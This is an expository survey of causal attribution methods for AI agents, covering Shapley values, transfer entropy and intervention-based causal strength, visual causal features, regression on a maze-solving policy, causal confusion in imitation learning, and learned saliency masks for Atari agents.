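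The dispute arose from SHAP, a widely used software package for computing Shapley values. In 2017 its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined the scores with conditional draws but approximated them with independent draws, which are easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the approximation was correct and the definition wrong, and warned other researchers against "improving" the software by estimating the conditional distribution more accurately.

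Even with independent draws, a feature's score depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the agent's policy. Suppose a model adds two independent inputs that can each be 1 or 2, and both are now 2. If the first input is usually 2 and the second rarely is, the second gets the higher score, although the model treats them identically. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum accept this because the score explains why the output differs from its average, and an unusual value contributes more to that difference.

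### Inputs that the agent never meets

Frye and colleagues defend conditional draws. In their census data, an independent draw could combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband". No such person exists, and we may learn little about how a model treats real people from its response to this combination. A model learns from examples in which certain features go together, and its training does not determine how it responds when those features are separated.

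Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on these data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Independent draws gave marital status a much higher score than relationship, while conditional draws gave the two features equal scores because they are so closely correlated. They think only the conditional draws handle the correlation properly. But conditional draws would also give equal scores if the network used only one of the two features and the other always matched it.

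An agent that follows the lamp and one that follows the buzzer produce the same log, so conditional draws give them the same scores. Independent draws distinguish them, but only by using inputs on which the signals disagree. Which signal the agent follows is irrelevant to a summary of how it behaves in its usual surroundings, but predicting what will happen if the lamp breaks requires this information, which conditional draws cannot provide.

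The objection is stronger against an average over many absurd inputs than against a single well-chosen intervention. Some altered inputs are unusual but possible, such as a broken lamp, while others are contradictory, such as a husband who has never married. An analyst can distinguish these cases by examining which altered inputs produce most of a feature's score.

Frye and colleagues also propose asymmetric Shapley values, which drop the symmetry axiom and average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the census data, they placed age, sex, native country and race before the other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, and accounted for roughly 3% of the network's 85% accuracy. Its asymmetric value was high because sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network also uses. The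 score therefore describes how a fact about a person relates to the output through all the other inputs, not what would happen if someone changed only the entry for sex.

### Excluding a feature and randomising it

The same choice arises in measuring causal strength from time series. Granger causality and transfer entropy exclude a feature from a predictor. *Information flows in causal networks* (Ay and Polani, 2008) instead proposes defining the strength of a causal effect through interventions. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues reuse its main example against transfer entropy, in which two series keep copying each other.

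Transfer entropy also fails for an agent that copies what it sees on a screen while the screen shows the agent's previous action. If both copy perfectly, the agent repeats one action forever, and the transfer entropy from the screen is 0 bits, as it was for the synchronised oscillators, even though the screen determines every action. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) describes the general problem that a series may be very well predicted by its own past without being caused by it.

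The problem remains when copying is imperfect. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, the transfer entropy from the screen to the action is about 0.21 bits. If the error rate drops to 1%, the transfer entropy falls to about 0.06 bits, although the agent follows the screen more closely. For the same change, the measure of Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues rises from 0.53 to 0.92 bits.

They think of each arrow in a causal graph as a wire. To measure an arrow's strength, they cut the wire and feed the open end with random values that have the same distribution as the original signal but no connection to anything else. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the system's behaviour before and after the cut. For a feature X, an action A and the action's other direct causes Z, this is

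C(X → A) = Σ P(x, a, z) log₂ [P(a | x, z) / Σₓ′ P(a | x′, z) P(x′)]

If we replace P(x′) with P(x′ | z), the denominator becomes P(a | z) and the expression becomes the predictive gain I(A; X | Z). Excluding a feature therefore corresponds to drawing its value conditional on z, while randomising it corresponds to drawing its value independently of z. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues prove that C is never smaller than the predictive gain, and that the two are equal if X and Z are independent. Predictive gain underestimates causal strength when the feature's value can be inferred from the other causes.

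If an agent accepts queries, the analyst can shuffle the values of one feature across a set of recorded inputs, run the agent on the altered inputs and compare its actions with the original ones. A log alone may not be enough, because the formula requires P(a | x, z) even for combinations of x and z that never occur. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues note that nobody can learn these probabilities from observations, even with the correct causal graph.

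Their most extreme example amounts to an agent that raises an alarm only if two sensors disagree. If the sensors always agree and are on half the time, the agent never raises the alarm, so its log contains no variation to predict. Randomising either sensor alone makes the alarm go off half the time, which gives that sensor a causal strength of 1 bit. Randomising both sensors independently also gives 1 bit. But if the analyst replaces both with values from the same recorded moment, the sensors still agree and the alarm stays off. Their method therefore gives each severed wire its own independent values.

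This example also counts against Ay and Polani's own measure, which holds the other causes fixed by intervention. If the second sensor copies the first, setting the first also fixes the second. The second then no longer varies, so the measure gives it a strength of zero.

Randomising features one at a time can also miss an influence. Suppose a prompt states an instruction in five places and the agent follows the majority. Randomising any one or two of the copies changes nothing, because at least three copies still agree. Each copy therefore has a strength of zero, even though the five together determine the action. The strength in bits also doesn't measure each feature's share in the action. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues didn't intend their measure to be read as a contribution.

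### Visual causes and the features people name

So far the features have been separate inputs, like a lamp and a buzzer. An agent that is shown an image receives pixels, and a feature such as "a green wall" is a pattern in them. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) observe that pixels make up such a feature rather than cause it, so nobody can change the feature without changing pixels. They ask which patterns in an image count as causes of a behaviour.

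In the main example, two hidden coins determine an image. The image contains a vertical bar if the first coin lands heads and a horizontal bar if the second does. The behaviour is more likely if the image contains a horizontal bar. It is also more likely if the first coin lands heads, whatever the image shows. Suppose the behaviour's probability is 0.1, plus 0.3 if the first coin lands heads and 0.4 if there is a horizontal bar.

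| Image | Probability of the behaviour when someone sees the image | Probability when someone sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | 0.8 | 0.65 |

Seeing a vertical bar reveals how the first coin landed, but drawing one doesn't affect the coin. Chalupka and colleagues put two images in the same observational class if the behaviour is equally probable when either is observed, and in the same causal class if it is equally probable when either is set by intervention. This example has four observational classes and two causal ones. The visual cause of the behaviour is the variable that indicates an image's causal class, here whether a horizontal bar is present.

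The causal coarsening theorem holds that, for almost all probability distributions, images in the same observational class are also in the same causal class, so each causal class is an observational class or a union of several. An analyst can therefore run fewer experiments by sorting the images by how well they predict the behaviour and then testing one image from each class. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem to continuous variables by dividing them into bins.

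"Almost all" excludes exact coincidences. If the first coin also added 0.4, the observed probability of the behaviour would be 0.5 both for images with only a vertical bar and for images with only a horizontal bar. These images would form one observational class, but setting them would give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. With limited data, a near coincidence looks the same as an exact one, so it is safer to test several images from each class.

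For a maze agent, the hidden coin could be the memory that led the agent into the green corridor. The theorem helps when the analyst has only single frames and can't see this memory. If an agent acts on the current image alone, its action probabilities are the same whether the analyst observes an image or sets it, so the two sets of classes coincide. The theorem covers only images that occur, so it can't separate a lamp from a buzzer if their states always match.

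Chalupka and colleagues tested their method on simulated images with bars. They used the theorem to label the images, trained a network on the labels, and used it to make small changes that should switch the visual cause on or off. Almost 40% of the first changes failed because the network hadn't learned the exact boundary between the causal classes from the labels alone. After twenty rounds of checking the altered images against the simulated behaviour and retraining, about 6% failed.

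Their definitions can also help decide whether a feature someone names is precise enough for an intervention. "The prompt mentions a deadline" covers both a deadline in ten minutes and one next year. If the agent responds differently to the two, "add a deadline" doesn't have a single effect, and the result depends on which deadline the analyst wrote. The feature is too coarse because it mixes causal classes. A feature that is too fine is less of a problem, because an analyst who distinguishes two shades of green that affect the agent equally only runs unnecessary experiments.

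The analyst must also be able to change the feature without changing other relevant features. By Chalupka and colleagues' definition, an intervention on the visual cause must leave the image's other predictive features unchanged. This can be difficult when features share pixels, as an image's brightness and shapes do, and Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that it is sometimes impossible. Similarly, an analyst who makes a prompt more urgent may also make it longer or ruder. Adding the urgency in several wordings would show whether the agent responds to urgency or to something else that one wording introduced.

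## Logged behaviour: regressions and forecasts of what an agent will do

A log contains no interventions, but it is sometimes enough to work out what an intervention would do. The analyst compares cases that agree on every confounder and differ in the feature, and then averages over the confounders:

P(A | do(X = x)) = Σ P(A | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

where Z stands for the confounders and the sum runs over their values z. In the town with the umbrellas, Z is the rain, and the formula gives 1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.37 both with and without umbrellas. This matches the 37% of wet days under the mayor's order, and nobody had to issue the order.

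The formula works only if the log records all the relevant inputs, and an imperfect record of a confounder may not be enough. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that a recorded variable can contain information about a hidden context that an expert was responding to. The variable then helps predict the expert's actions without causing them.

The formula also requires overlap, which means that each relevant value of the feature occurs with each value of the confounders. The town's records include 3 rainy days without umbrellas and 7 dry days with them. If people had carried umbrellas on every rainy day and no others, we couldn't tell from the records how often the street is wet on a dry day with umbrellas. A regression would still return a number, because it assumes a simple relationship and extends it to combinations that never occurred,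 but we couldn't use the records to test that assumption.

### A mouse that wants cheese or a corner

The 2023 paper *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* studies a neural network that moves a mouse through mazes, under unusually good conditions for analysing logs. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. The network has no memory and sees the whole maze at every step, so only what it sees at that step can affect its next action, apart from chance. A program generated the mazes at random, so the agent's earlier choices couldn't have shaped them. This removes the kind of confounding that affected the corridor with green walls.

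The researchers considered only mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. After watching recordings, they suspected that the choice depended on how close the decision square, the cheese and the corner were to each other. They measured these distances in several ways and fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of reaching the cheese from a weighted sum of features, on 8,000 mazes. They checked it on 2,000 others. Using four distances, the regression was 83.3% accurate at predicting whether the mouse reached the cheese. Always guessing that it would was 69.1% accurate, so the regression removed almost half of the errors.

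| Distance | Sign of its coefficient | Support after the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, in a straight line | negative | strong |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | negative | strong |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | negative | weak |
| Decision square to corner, in a straight line | positive | none: a statistical artefact |

A negative coefficient means that the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when the distance is larger. In the joint regression, the coefficient for the mouse's distance from the corner was positive. This puzzled the researchers, who had expected a mouse far from the corner to be less interested in cheese. The coefficient was negative when this distance was the only variable. Despite the unexpected sign in the joint regression, dropping the distance clearly reduced accuracy.

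A reader, Dan Braun, objected that the coefficients of correlated features are hard to interpret and that even their signs may mislead. Suppose the mouse is deterred only by the length of the detour, which is the path length minus the straight-line distance. The best regression then gives the path length a negative coefficient and the straight-line distance an equally large positive one. The second coefficient is positive because, among mazes with equally long paths, a larger straight-line distance means a smaller detour, not because the mouse is attracted to distant cheese.

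Correlation between distances also makes their coefficients unstable. Each coefficient depends on comparisons between mazes that differ in one distance and agree on the others. If two distances nearly always rise and fall together, few mazes allow this comparison, which is a milder form of missing overlap. Chance or a slight misfit in the regression can then determine the coefficient's sign.

Peli, a member of the research group, reanalysed the behaviour with 10,000 new runs, of which 5,239 had a decision square. The two distances between the decision square and the cheese had a correlation of 0.886. The variance inflation factor measures how much such correlations increase the variance of a coefficient, and values above 4 are a common warning sign. It was about 4.65 for these two distances, so their standard errors were a little more than twice what they would be without the correlation.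 For the distance from the cheese to the corner, the factor was 1.05.

To test the signs, Peli fitted a separate regression for each of eleven features. Six of them predicted the outcome better than always guessing "cheese", which was right 71.4% of the time, and all six had negative coefficients. The distance from the decision square to the corner was not one of the six. Peli then fitted a regression on all six together and averaged the results over 2,000 random splits of the data. Three distances kept clearly negative coefficients, while the other coefficients became positive or fell to almost zero. In regressions on 200 random subsets of the features, the two distances between the decision square and the cheese never changed sign. The distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign a few times, and the remaining features changed sign much more often.

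This procedure is good at exposing artefacts, but a stable sign doesn't establish an influence. If an agent follows only a lamp, and a buzzer nearly always goes on and off with the lamp, a regression that leaves out the lamp will give the buzzer a stable positive coefficient. Conversely, in the detour example, the coefficient on straight-line distance may change sign when path length is added to the regression, even though the distance does influence the agent. Peli also describes the procedure as not fully rigorous.

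Dropping features gave a similarly ambiguous result. The three surviving distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The distance from the cheese to the corner alone gave 77.3%, so the two distances between the decision square and the cheese added about five percentage points. But dropping either one lowered accuracy by less than a point, because the other carried most of the same information. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance did not lower accuracy, so the support for that feature is weak.

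The researchers' confidence that the number of steps affects the mouse's choice comes partly from mazes they edited by hand. Lengthening the path to the cheese while keeping all straight-line distances the same reliably made the mouse less likely to turn towards it. They measured the first move from the decision square, not how often the mouse reached the cheese, because a random policy has more chances to stray on a longer path even if the mouse is no less inclined to go for the cheese. Changing the straight-line distance alone was harder, and the few edits they managed gave mixed results.

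### Forecasting people who may be watching each other

Regressions on a few named distances are easy to inspect but can miss complicated influences. Makansi and colleagues measured how much neural networks that forecast the paths of pedestrians, vehicles and basketball players gain from data on nearby people and vehicles. They used a variant of the Shapley value and also compared forecasting errors with and without these neighbours.

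The table gives the final-position error for two of the forecasters. Each forecaster predicts several paths, and the error is the distance from the true end point to the closest predicted end point. The values are comparable only within a row.

| Recordings | Trajectron++, with neighbours | Without | Trajectron++Edge, with neighbours | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians (ETH-UCY) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
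| University campus (SDD) | 2.05 | 2.07 | 2.14 | 2.16 |
| City traffic (nuScenes) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Professional basketball (SportVU) | 5.31 | 8.98 | 5.22 | 11.18 |

Removing the neighbours barely changed the error on the three standard datasets, but on the basketball data it raised the error by 69% for one forecaster and more than doubled it for the other. Makansi and colleagues also added random neighbours, taken from another scene or another time. On the standard datasets, these contributed about as much as the real neighbours, so the forecasters weren't distinguishing between the two. On the basketball data, real neighbours contributed far more.

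Pedestrians may influence each other even when the score is near zero. The forecaster may have failed to learn the influence, since training minimises average error and encounters that change someone's path are rare and short. Data on neighbours can also add little to a pedestrian's own past path, because someone who has begun to swerve is easy to forecast without information about whom they are avoiding. Makansi and colleagues argue that if an influence is already known to exist, a score near zero points to a failure of the forecaster.

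The basketball results show how much the score depends on the forecaster. Trajectron++ combines all neighbours of one type into a single input, while Trajectron++Edge, which Makansi and colleagues built, can learn a separate connection to each neighbour. Removing the neighbours raised the error by 3.67 for Trajectron++ and 5.96 for Trajectron++Edge. Both forecasters were given the same games, so the gap can't come from a difference in how much the players influenced each other. On the standard datasets, though, including neighbours barely improved even the stronger forecaster's predictions. The researchers conclude that these recordings are poorly suited to testing whether forecasters learn interactions.

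A large score may also overstate the neighbours' influence. Makansi and colleagues removed neighbours from the input of a forecaster trained with them, whereas a Granger test would train a second forecaster without them. Part of the increase in basketball may therefore occur because a player alone on the court is unlike the training data. Replacing the neighbours with players from other games led to the same conclusions, but those scenes also differ from the training data.

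Later forecasters can depend on more detailed social information. The forecaster in *Socialality Anchors* (2026) sorts neighbours by whether they belong to the target pedestrian's group. Its predictions got worse when the grouping was removed or assigned at random, and were worst when all neighbours were put into one group. These tests changed the forecaster's input, so they show what the forecaster uses. Finding out what the pedestrians respond to would require changing who walks beside them.

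### When the forecaster takes the wheel

In imitation learning, engineers record an expert performing a task and train a network to do the same. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains the network to predict the expert's action from the expert's observations. The network is a forecasting model fitted to logged behaviour. When the engineers put it in control, they find out whether it relies on the features that caused the expert's actions.

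de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, because the driver usually keeps braking for a while. Once in control, it brakes only if the light is on, and the light comes on only if it brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and drives better.

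This failure is called causal confusion. The light influences the network's braking but not the human driver's. An analyst who studies a log of the driver therefore cannot be certain what influences the network, even if the network correctly predicts every action in that log.

de Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two control tasks and three Atari games. In the confounded version, they added the expert's previous action to the observations, for example as a small number on the screen. In the original version, the networks saw the ordinary screen, or random noise in place of the previous action. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out data. With enough demonstrations, those trained on the original version approached the expert's performance, while those trained on the confounded version needed many more demonstrations or never got there. In the game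 Pong, the confounded network had the lower prediction error and still played worse.

They found the same pattern in earlier results on simulated driving, where one network received the car's past positions and another did not. The network with the history predicted the demonstrations better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4.

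De Haan and colleagues tried to find the real causes with a statistical test on the log from MountainCar, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They calculated how much information each feature gives about the expert's action, first by itself and then given the previous state and action.

| Feature | Information about the action, in bits | Given the previous state and action |
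|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (not a cause) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

By itself, the previous action looks almost as important as the stronger cause. After conditioning, it has the highest score of all, but the true values for the last column are all zero, and the scores differ only because of estimation error. The previous action can't add information because it is already among the conditions. The real causes can't add any either, because the car's state follows exactly from its previous state and action. This is the same failure of faithfulness as in the synchronised oscillators, and de Haan and colleagues expect it in many realistic tasks, because at least part of the state often follows exactly from the past.

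They therefore tried two kinds of intervention. In the first, they trained a single network to imitate the expert using any subset of the features, let it act with different subsets, and kept the features that led to high rewards. This identified the right features on MountainCar and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, after tens of trial runs. In the second, they asked the expert how to act in situations where the subsets led to different actions. This worked on the same two tasks, but not on the Atari games. Asking the expert tests more directly what influences the expert, since rewards only show which features help an imitator succeed.

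Later remedies need less access or use other evidence. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, intervene only on a run's starting state and prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a real cause of the expert's actions. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where human experts looked, evidence about their inputs that an ordinary log lacks. Searching subsets remains difficult for images. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), an encoded image consists of 153,600 numbers, far too many to try every subset.

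### Copying the last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, identified a common form of causal confusion in which the misleading feature is the expert's previous action. For example, a driver might wait at a red light and set off when it turns green. In a 100-step log of this, a rule that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong only once, when the light changes. But if the rule controlled the car, the car would never set off. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem, and expect it when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can infer past actions from its observations, for instance by comparing two video frames.

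In one experiment, imitators were trained on six simulated robots, using two successive observations that showed the positions of the joints but not their speeds. A small network was then used to predict each agent's next action from its last nine actions alone. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For Hopper, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the imitator. The tasks with the largest increases in predictability tended to have the lowest rewards relative to the expert. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

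However, predictable actions are only indirect evidence of copying. A robot that has fallen over may act predictably whatever made it fall. Wen and colleagues strengthened the evidence by discouraging the imitator from using the previous action. During training, a second network was trained to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal representation, and the imitator learned to prevent this while keeping whatever the previous and next actions had in common. With a further limit on how much information the representation could hold, the average reward for Hopper rose from 293 with ordinary cloning to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. Without that limit, the reward was still higher than with ordinary cloning, at 683, although the error in predicting the expert's next action was about ten times as large.

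Hiding the past is not a general solution, because the history contains real causes as well as the misleading one. In five of the six tasks, ordinary imitators with two observations did better than those with one, because a single observation doesn't show how fast the joints are moving.

*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the predictability test on three simulated manipulation tasks. Older networks that output a single best action were again more predictable than the experts. Newer diffusion policies, which start from random noise and gradually refine it into a sequence of actions, were much less predictable from their previous action than the experts were. Training them to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones brought their predictability close to the experts'. On average, the success rate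 of policies with long histories tripled.

Past actions are only one source of misleading correlations in a history. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trace the wider problem to a lack of overlap between the histories in the training data and those a robot encounters in use. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and expert demonstrations cover few of them, so a robot that makes a mistake the experts never made has a history unlike any it was trained on.

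In one of their tasks, the robot has to enter a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions change between attempts, so it must keep track of how many digits it has entered. The researchers added a training objective that rewarded the network for representing this number correctly. Its accuracy improved on new expert demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts it fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had evidently learned signs of progress that were reliable only in expert behaviour.

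Their own method gives the robot a few key moments instead of its full history, such as each time it pressed a button. A separate vision-language model picks out these moments. Many different histories then look the same to the robot, so training is more likely to have covered them. On four real-world tasks, success rates were 70% higher than with the best alternative. But someone must specify in advance which events matter for each task, so the method relies on prior knowledge of the causes.

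Collecting more demonstrations may not help either. Park and Levine (2026) used scripted experts in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that resemble human demonstrators and can generate up to 200,000 steps per second. On two tasks, they trained imitators on a continuous stream of new data, which rules out a shortage of examples. Imitators that chose each action from the current state almost always failed, while those that committed to 25 actions at a time did much better. Small errors may accumulate faster when an imitator chooses more often. The experts' actions may also depend on earlier events that the current state doesn't reveal, in which case the imitators lack a relevant input however many steps the log contains.

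## Learned masks: Granger causality adapted to reinforcement learning agents

A network that predicts an agent's actions from a log may rely on different features than the agent does. An analyst who can query the agent avoids this problem by hiding a feature from the agent itself and observing how its output changes. But testing every feature in every situation takes many queries, so several research groups have trained a second network to predict which parts of an input matter. Most of this work concerns agents that learned to play video games by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error to earn more reward.

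### Predicting the effect of hiding an input

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, developed the idea for models that give a single answer, such as image classifiers. They start with a trained model, a set of inputs and the correct answer for each input. For every input X, they compare the model's error on the whole input with its error when they hide feature i:

Δεᵢ = ε(X without i) − ε(X)

Dividing each difference by the sum of all the differences turns them into shares, and a second network learns to predict these shares from the input. Preparing the training data takes N(p + 1) queries for N inputs with p features each. In a test on photographs, the hidden features were blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, so each photograph had 196 features and took 197 queries. After training, the second network can score a new input without the correct answer or any queries to the model.

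Schwab and Karlen justify the word "causal" with Granger's definition. Observational data can't confirm the definition's two main assumptions, but Schwab and Karlen argue that both hold automatically for a computer program, because the inputs precede the output and, on deterministic hardware, nothing else affects it. They caution that the scores measure how much each input improves the model's accuracy and don't show that the input causes the outcome in the real world.

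To test the scores, they hid the 30% of pixels with the highest scores in 100 photographs of gorillas and zebras. The classifier's confidence fell significantly more than when the best alternative method chose the pixels. On handwritten digits, where they hid 10% of the pixels, their method was about as good as the best alternative. They also applied it to a random forest, a collection of decision trees, that classified short messages as positive or negative, and hid words by deleting them. A random forest has no gradients, so in this example the method used only inputs and outputs.

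CXPlain needs a correct answer for every training input, but an analyst studying a game-playing agent rarely has a list of the best moves. CXPlain also treats each input separately, while an agent makes a series of connected decisions.

### From single answers to sequences of actions

*Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2021) adapted the approach to agents that play Atari games. At each step, these agents receive the last four frames of the game, so each temporal feature covers four frames. The paper defines a group of temporal features as a cause of a sequence of actions if the agent chooses better actions with all its information than without that group.

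Let a*ₜ be the best possible action at step t, aₜ the agent's action when it sees everything, and a′ₜ its action when the analyst hides a group of features G. The group's contribution is

Δε(G) = Σ γᵗ [L(a*ₜ, a′ₜ) − L(a*ₜ, aₜ)]

where L measures the distance between two actions and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. For discrete actions, L is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution over actions into another. Shi and colleagues can add a second term that compares the agent's estimates of its future reward in the same way. If Δε(G) is positive, the group contains at least one cause.

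The best action is usually unknown, and Shi and colleagues remove it with the triangle inequality. One side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two together, so

L(a*ₜ, a′ₜ) − L(a*ₜ, aₜ) ≤ L(a′ₜ, aₜ)

The right-hand side contains only the agent's own actions. If hiding a group leaves every action unchanged, the right-hand side is zero and the group's contribution can't be positive. Shi and colleagues therefore look for the largest group they can hide without changing the agent's behaviour, and count whatever remains visible as the causes.

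They present the bound as a way around a missing quantity, but it also changes what the method measures. Suppose the best action is to brake, and a driving agent brakes with probability 0.6 when it can see a billboard and 0.9 when it can't. Hiding the billboard reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.1, so the billboard's contribution is −0.3. The original definition therefore doesn't count the billboard as a cause, even though it affects the agent. The distance between the agent's two actions is 0.3, so a mask that preserves the agent's behaviour has to leave the billboard visible. The original sum could also be zero for a feature that helps at one step and misleads at the next, but distances can't cancel because they are never negative.

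The definition identifies features that help the agent act well. The bound fits the intervention question better, because it identifies features that change the agent's actions, for better or worse. CXPlain has the same problem as the definition, because it measures errors against correct answers. A misleading feature therefore gets a negative difference, so the results are no longer shares of a whole.

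### Training the mask network

A mask that hides nothing also leaves every action unchanged, so the method needs a reason to hide things. Shi and colleagues train a network g that gives each pixel of the four frames a value between 0 and 1, and they multiply the frames by these values. Without the optional term for future reward, the network minimises

Σ γᵗ L(π(masked frames), π(full frames)) − β Σ ‖1 − g‖₁

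where π is the agent's policy. The first sum penalises changes in the agent's actions. The second rewards the network for darkening the picture, and β determines how strongly.

The researchers first record the agent's observations, actions and estimates of future reward over 10,000 episodes of 64 steps. They then train the mask network on these 640,000 steps while the agent stays fixed. Because the observations come from the recording, a changed action at one step doesn't alter what the agent sees at the next, so for an agent without memory, each term in the first sum measures only an immediate effect. No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero, and a mask that preserved every action perfectly would also satisfy a single-step objective. The sum and the discount affect only how training distributes the remaining errors.

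Shi and colleagues compared their temporal objective with two single-step alternatives, one based on CXPlain. They ran the agent twice from the same starting state, with and without the mask, so that early differences could affect later observations. All three objectives produced masks that preserved the agent's total reward, but masks from the temporal objective changed its behaviour least. The results are averages over seven episodes. One of the measures was nearly identical to the quantity that the temporal objective minimises, which gave that objective an advantage.

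A pixel's mask value depends on β and doesn't measure the size of the pixel's effect. Shi and colleagues point out that the two oldest frames may still matter even though they look faint in the masks. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used the dependence on β to rank features in an earlier, non-temporal version of the method. As the pressure to hide pixels increased for a simulated car, the visible region shrank towards the nearest parts of the lane markings.

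Multiplying a pixel by zero makes it black, so masking replaces every removed pixel with the same fixed baseline. In the game Tennis, the 2020 version couldn't hide relevant features that were already black, so the researchers had to brighten every pixel slightly before applying the mask. For the same reason, such a mask can't reveal that an agent responds to a lamp being off if an unlit lamp looks black.

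Shi and colleagues stress that their method doesn't depend on a particular agent model. This is true of the definition and the bound, which refer only to the agent's inputs and outputs, but the implementation uses the agent's internals. The first half of the mask network is a copy of the agent's own feature extractor, the layers that turn pixels into a more compact representation, and only the second half learns. Shi and colleagues chose this design to reduce overfitting and to keep the masks consistent with how the agent represents the screen. Training by gradient descent also requires passing derivatives back through the agent to find how each mask value affects its actions. An evaluator who can only query the agent couldn't train the network this way, and neither could one studying a random forest.

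The mask network doesn't need the feature extractor, since it could learn its own, but the gradients are harder to replace. One option is to measure the effect of hiding each feature first and then train on the results, as CXPlain does. Another is to train the mask by reinforcement learning, as *RICE* (2024) does with masks that cover whole time steps instead of pixels. The mask network receives a bonus for each step it masks, and a step's importance is the probability that the network leaves it unmasked. However, this approach measures which time steps matter most in an episode, not which features influence an action.

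### The agent as its own predictor

Shi and colleagues call their definition an adapted version of Granger causality, but it relies on a different kind of evidence. In Granger's test, the analyst fits two external predictors to a log and compares them. In CXPlain and the Atari work, the system under study makes both predictions, and the analyst intervenes by changing its input.

Some studies of game-playing agents use predictors separate from the agent. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) fits a linear forecasting model to each of 500 recorded runs of the game CoinRunner and applies Granger tests to the results. *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (2023) compares learned forecasting models to detect interactions between objects, and states that the Granger test "does not demonstrate causality".

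The difference matters most when features are redundant. An outside predictor that loses one feature can learn to use another that carries the same information, but a fixed agent can't relearn its policy when the analyst hides something. Take the lamp and buzzer that always go on and off together, with one agent that follows only the lamp and another that acts if either signal is on. When the signals are on, the methods give these results:

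| Procedure | Agent that follows only the lamp | Agent that acts if either signal is on |
|---|---|---|
| Granger's comparison of outside predictors, each signal given the other | neither signal | neither signal |
| Hiding one signal at a time from the agent | the lamp | neither signal |
| Hiding as much as possible without changing the action | the lamp | one of the two signals |

Both kinds of masking identify the lamp for the first agent, which no analysis of the log could do. For the second agent, CXPlain would compute a difference of zero for each signal, so it could not divide by their sum. A sparse mask shows one signal and hides the other, because showing both would increase the penalty without changing the agent's action. If one signal covers fewer pixels, the mask will tend to keep that one, regardless of how the agent treats them. A visible region in a sparse mask is therefore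 evidence that the region is enough for the agent, but a hidden region may still contain something the agent would use if the visible one disappeared.

The drawback of using the agent as its own predictor is that the agent has to respond to pictures that were not in its training data, whereas a separate predictor fitted without the lamp has learned to predict without it.

### The evidence from Atari

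Shi and colleagues compared their masks with three saliency methods, which score pixels by changes in the agent's output or by its gradients. They trained new policies that could see only the pixels each method selected. The table gives the average return over five training runs and also includes the 2020 mask, which ignores time.

| Game | Temporal mask (2021) | Earlier mask (2020) | SARFA | Gaussian blur | Gradients |
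|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,903 | 2,755 | 2,369 | 1,741 | 819 |
| Seaquest | 2,517 | 2,357 | 2,085 | 1,830 | 836 |

The 2020 and 2021 papers give the same scores for the blur and gradient methods, so the two masks' scores can probably be compared. The temporal mask beat the earlier one by about 5% on Enduro and 7% on Seaquest. The earlier mask, which lacked the temporal objective, already had roughly two thirds of the temporal mask's lead over SARFA, the best of the saliency methods.

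These returns show that the selected pixels contain enough information for a new policy to learn to play well, but not that the original agent used them. If that agent followed the lamp and a faulty mask showed only the buzzer, a new policy could learn to follow the buzzer and get the same return as with a correct mask. A mask that shows more of the screen also has an advantage in this test, whatever the original agent relied on.

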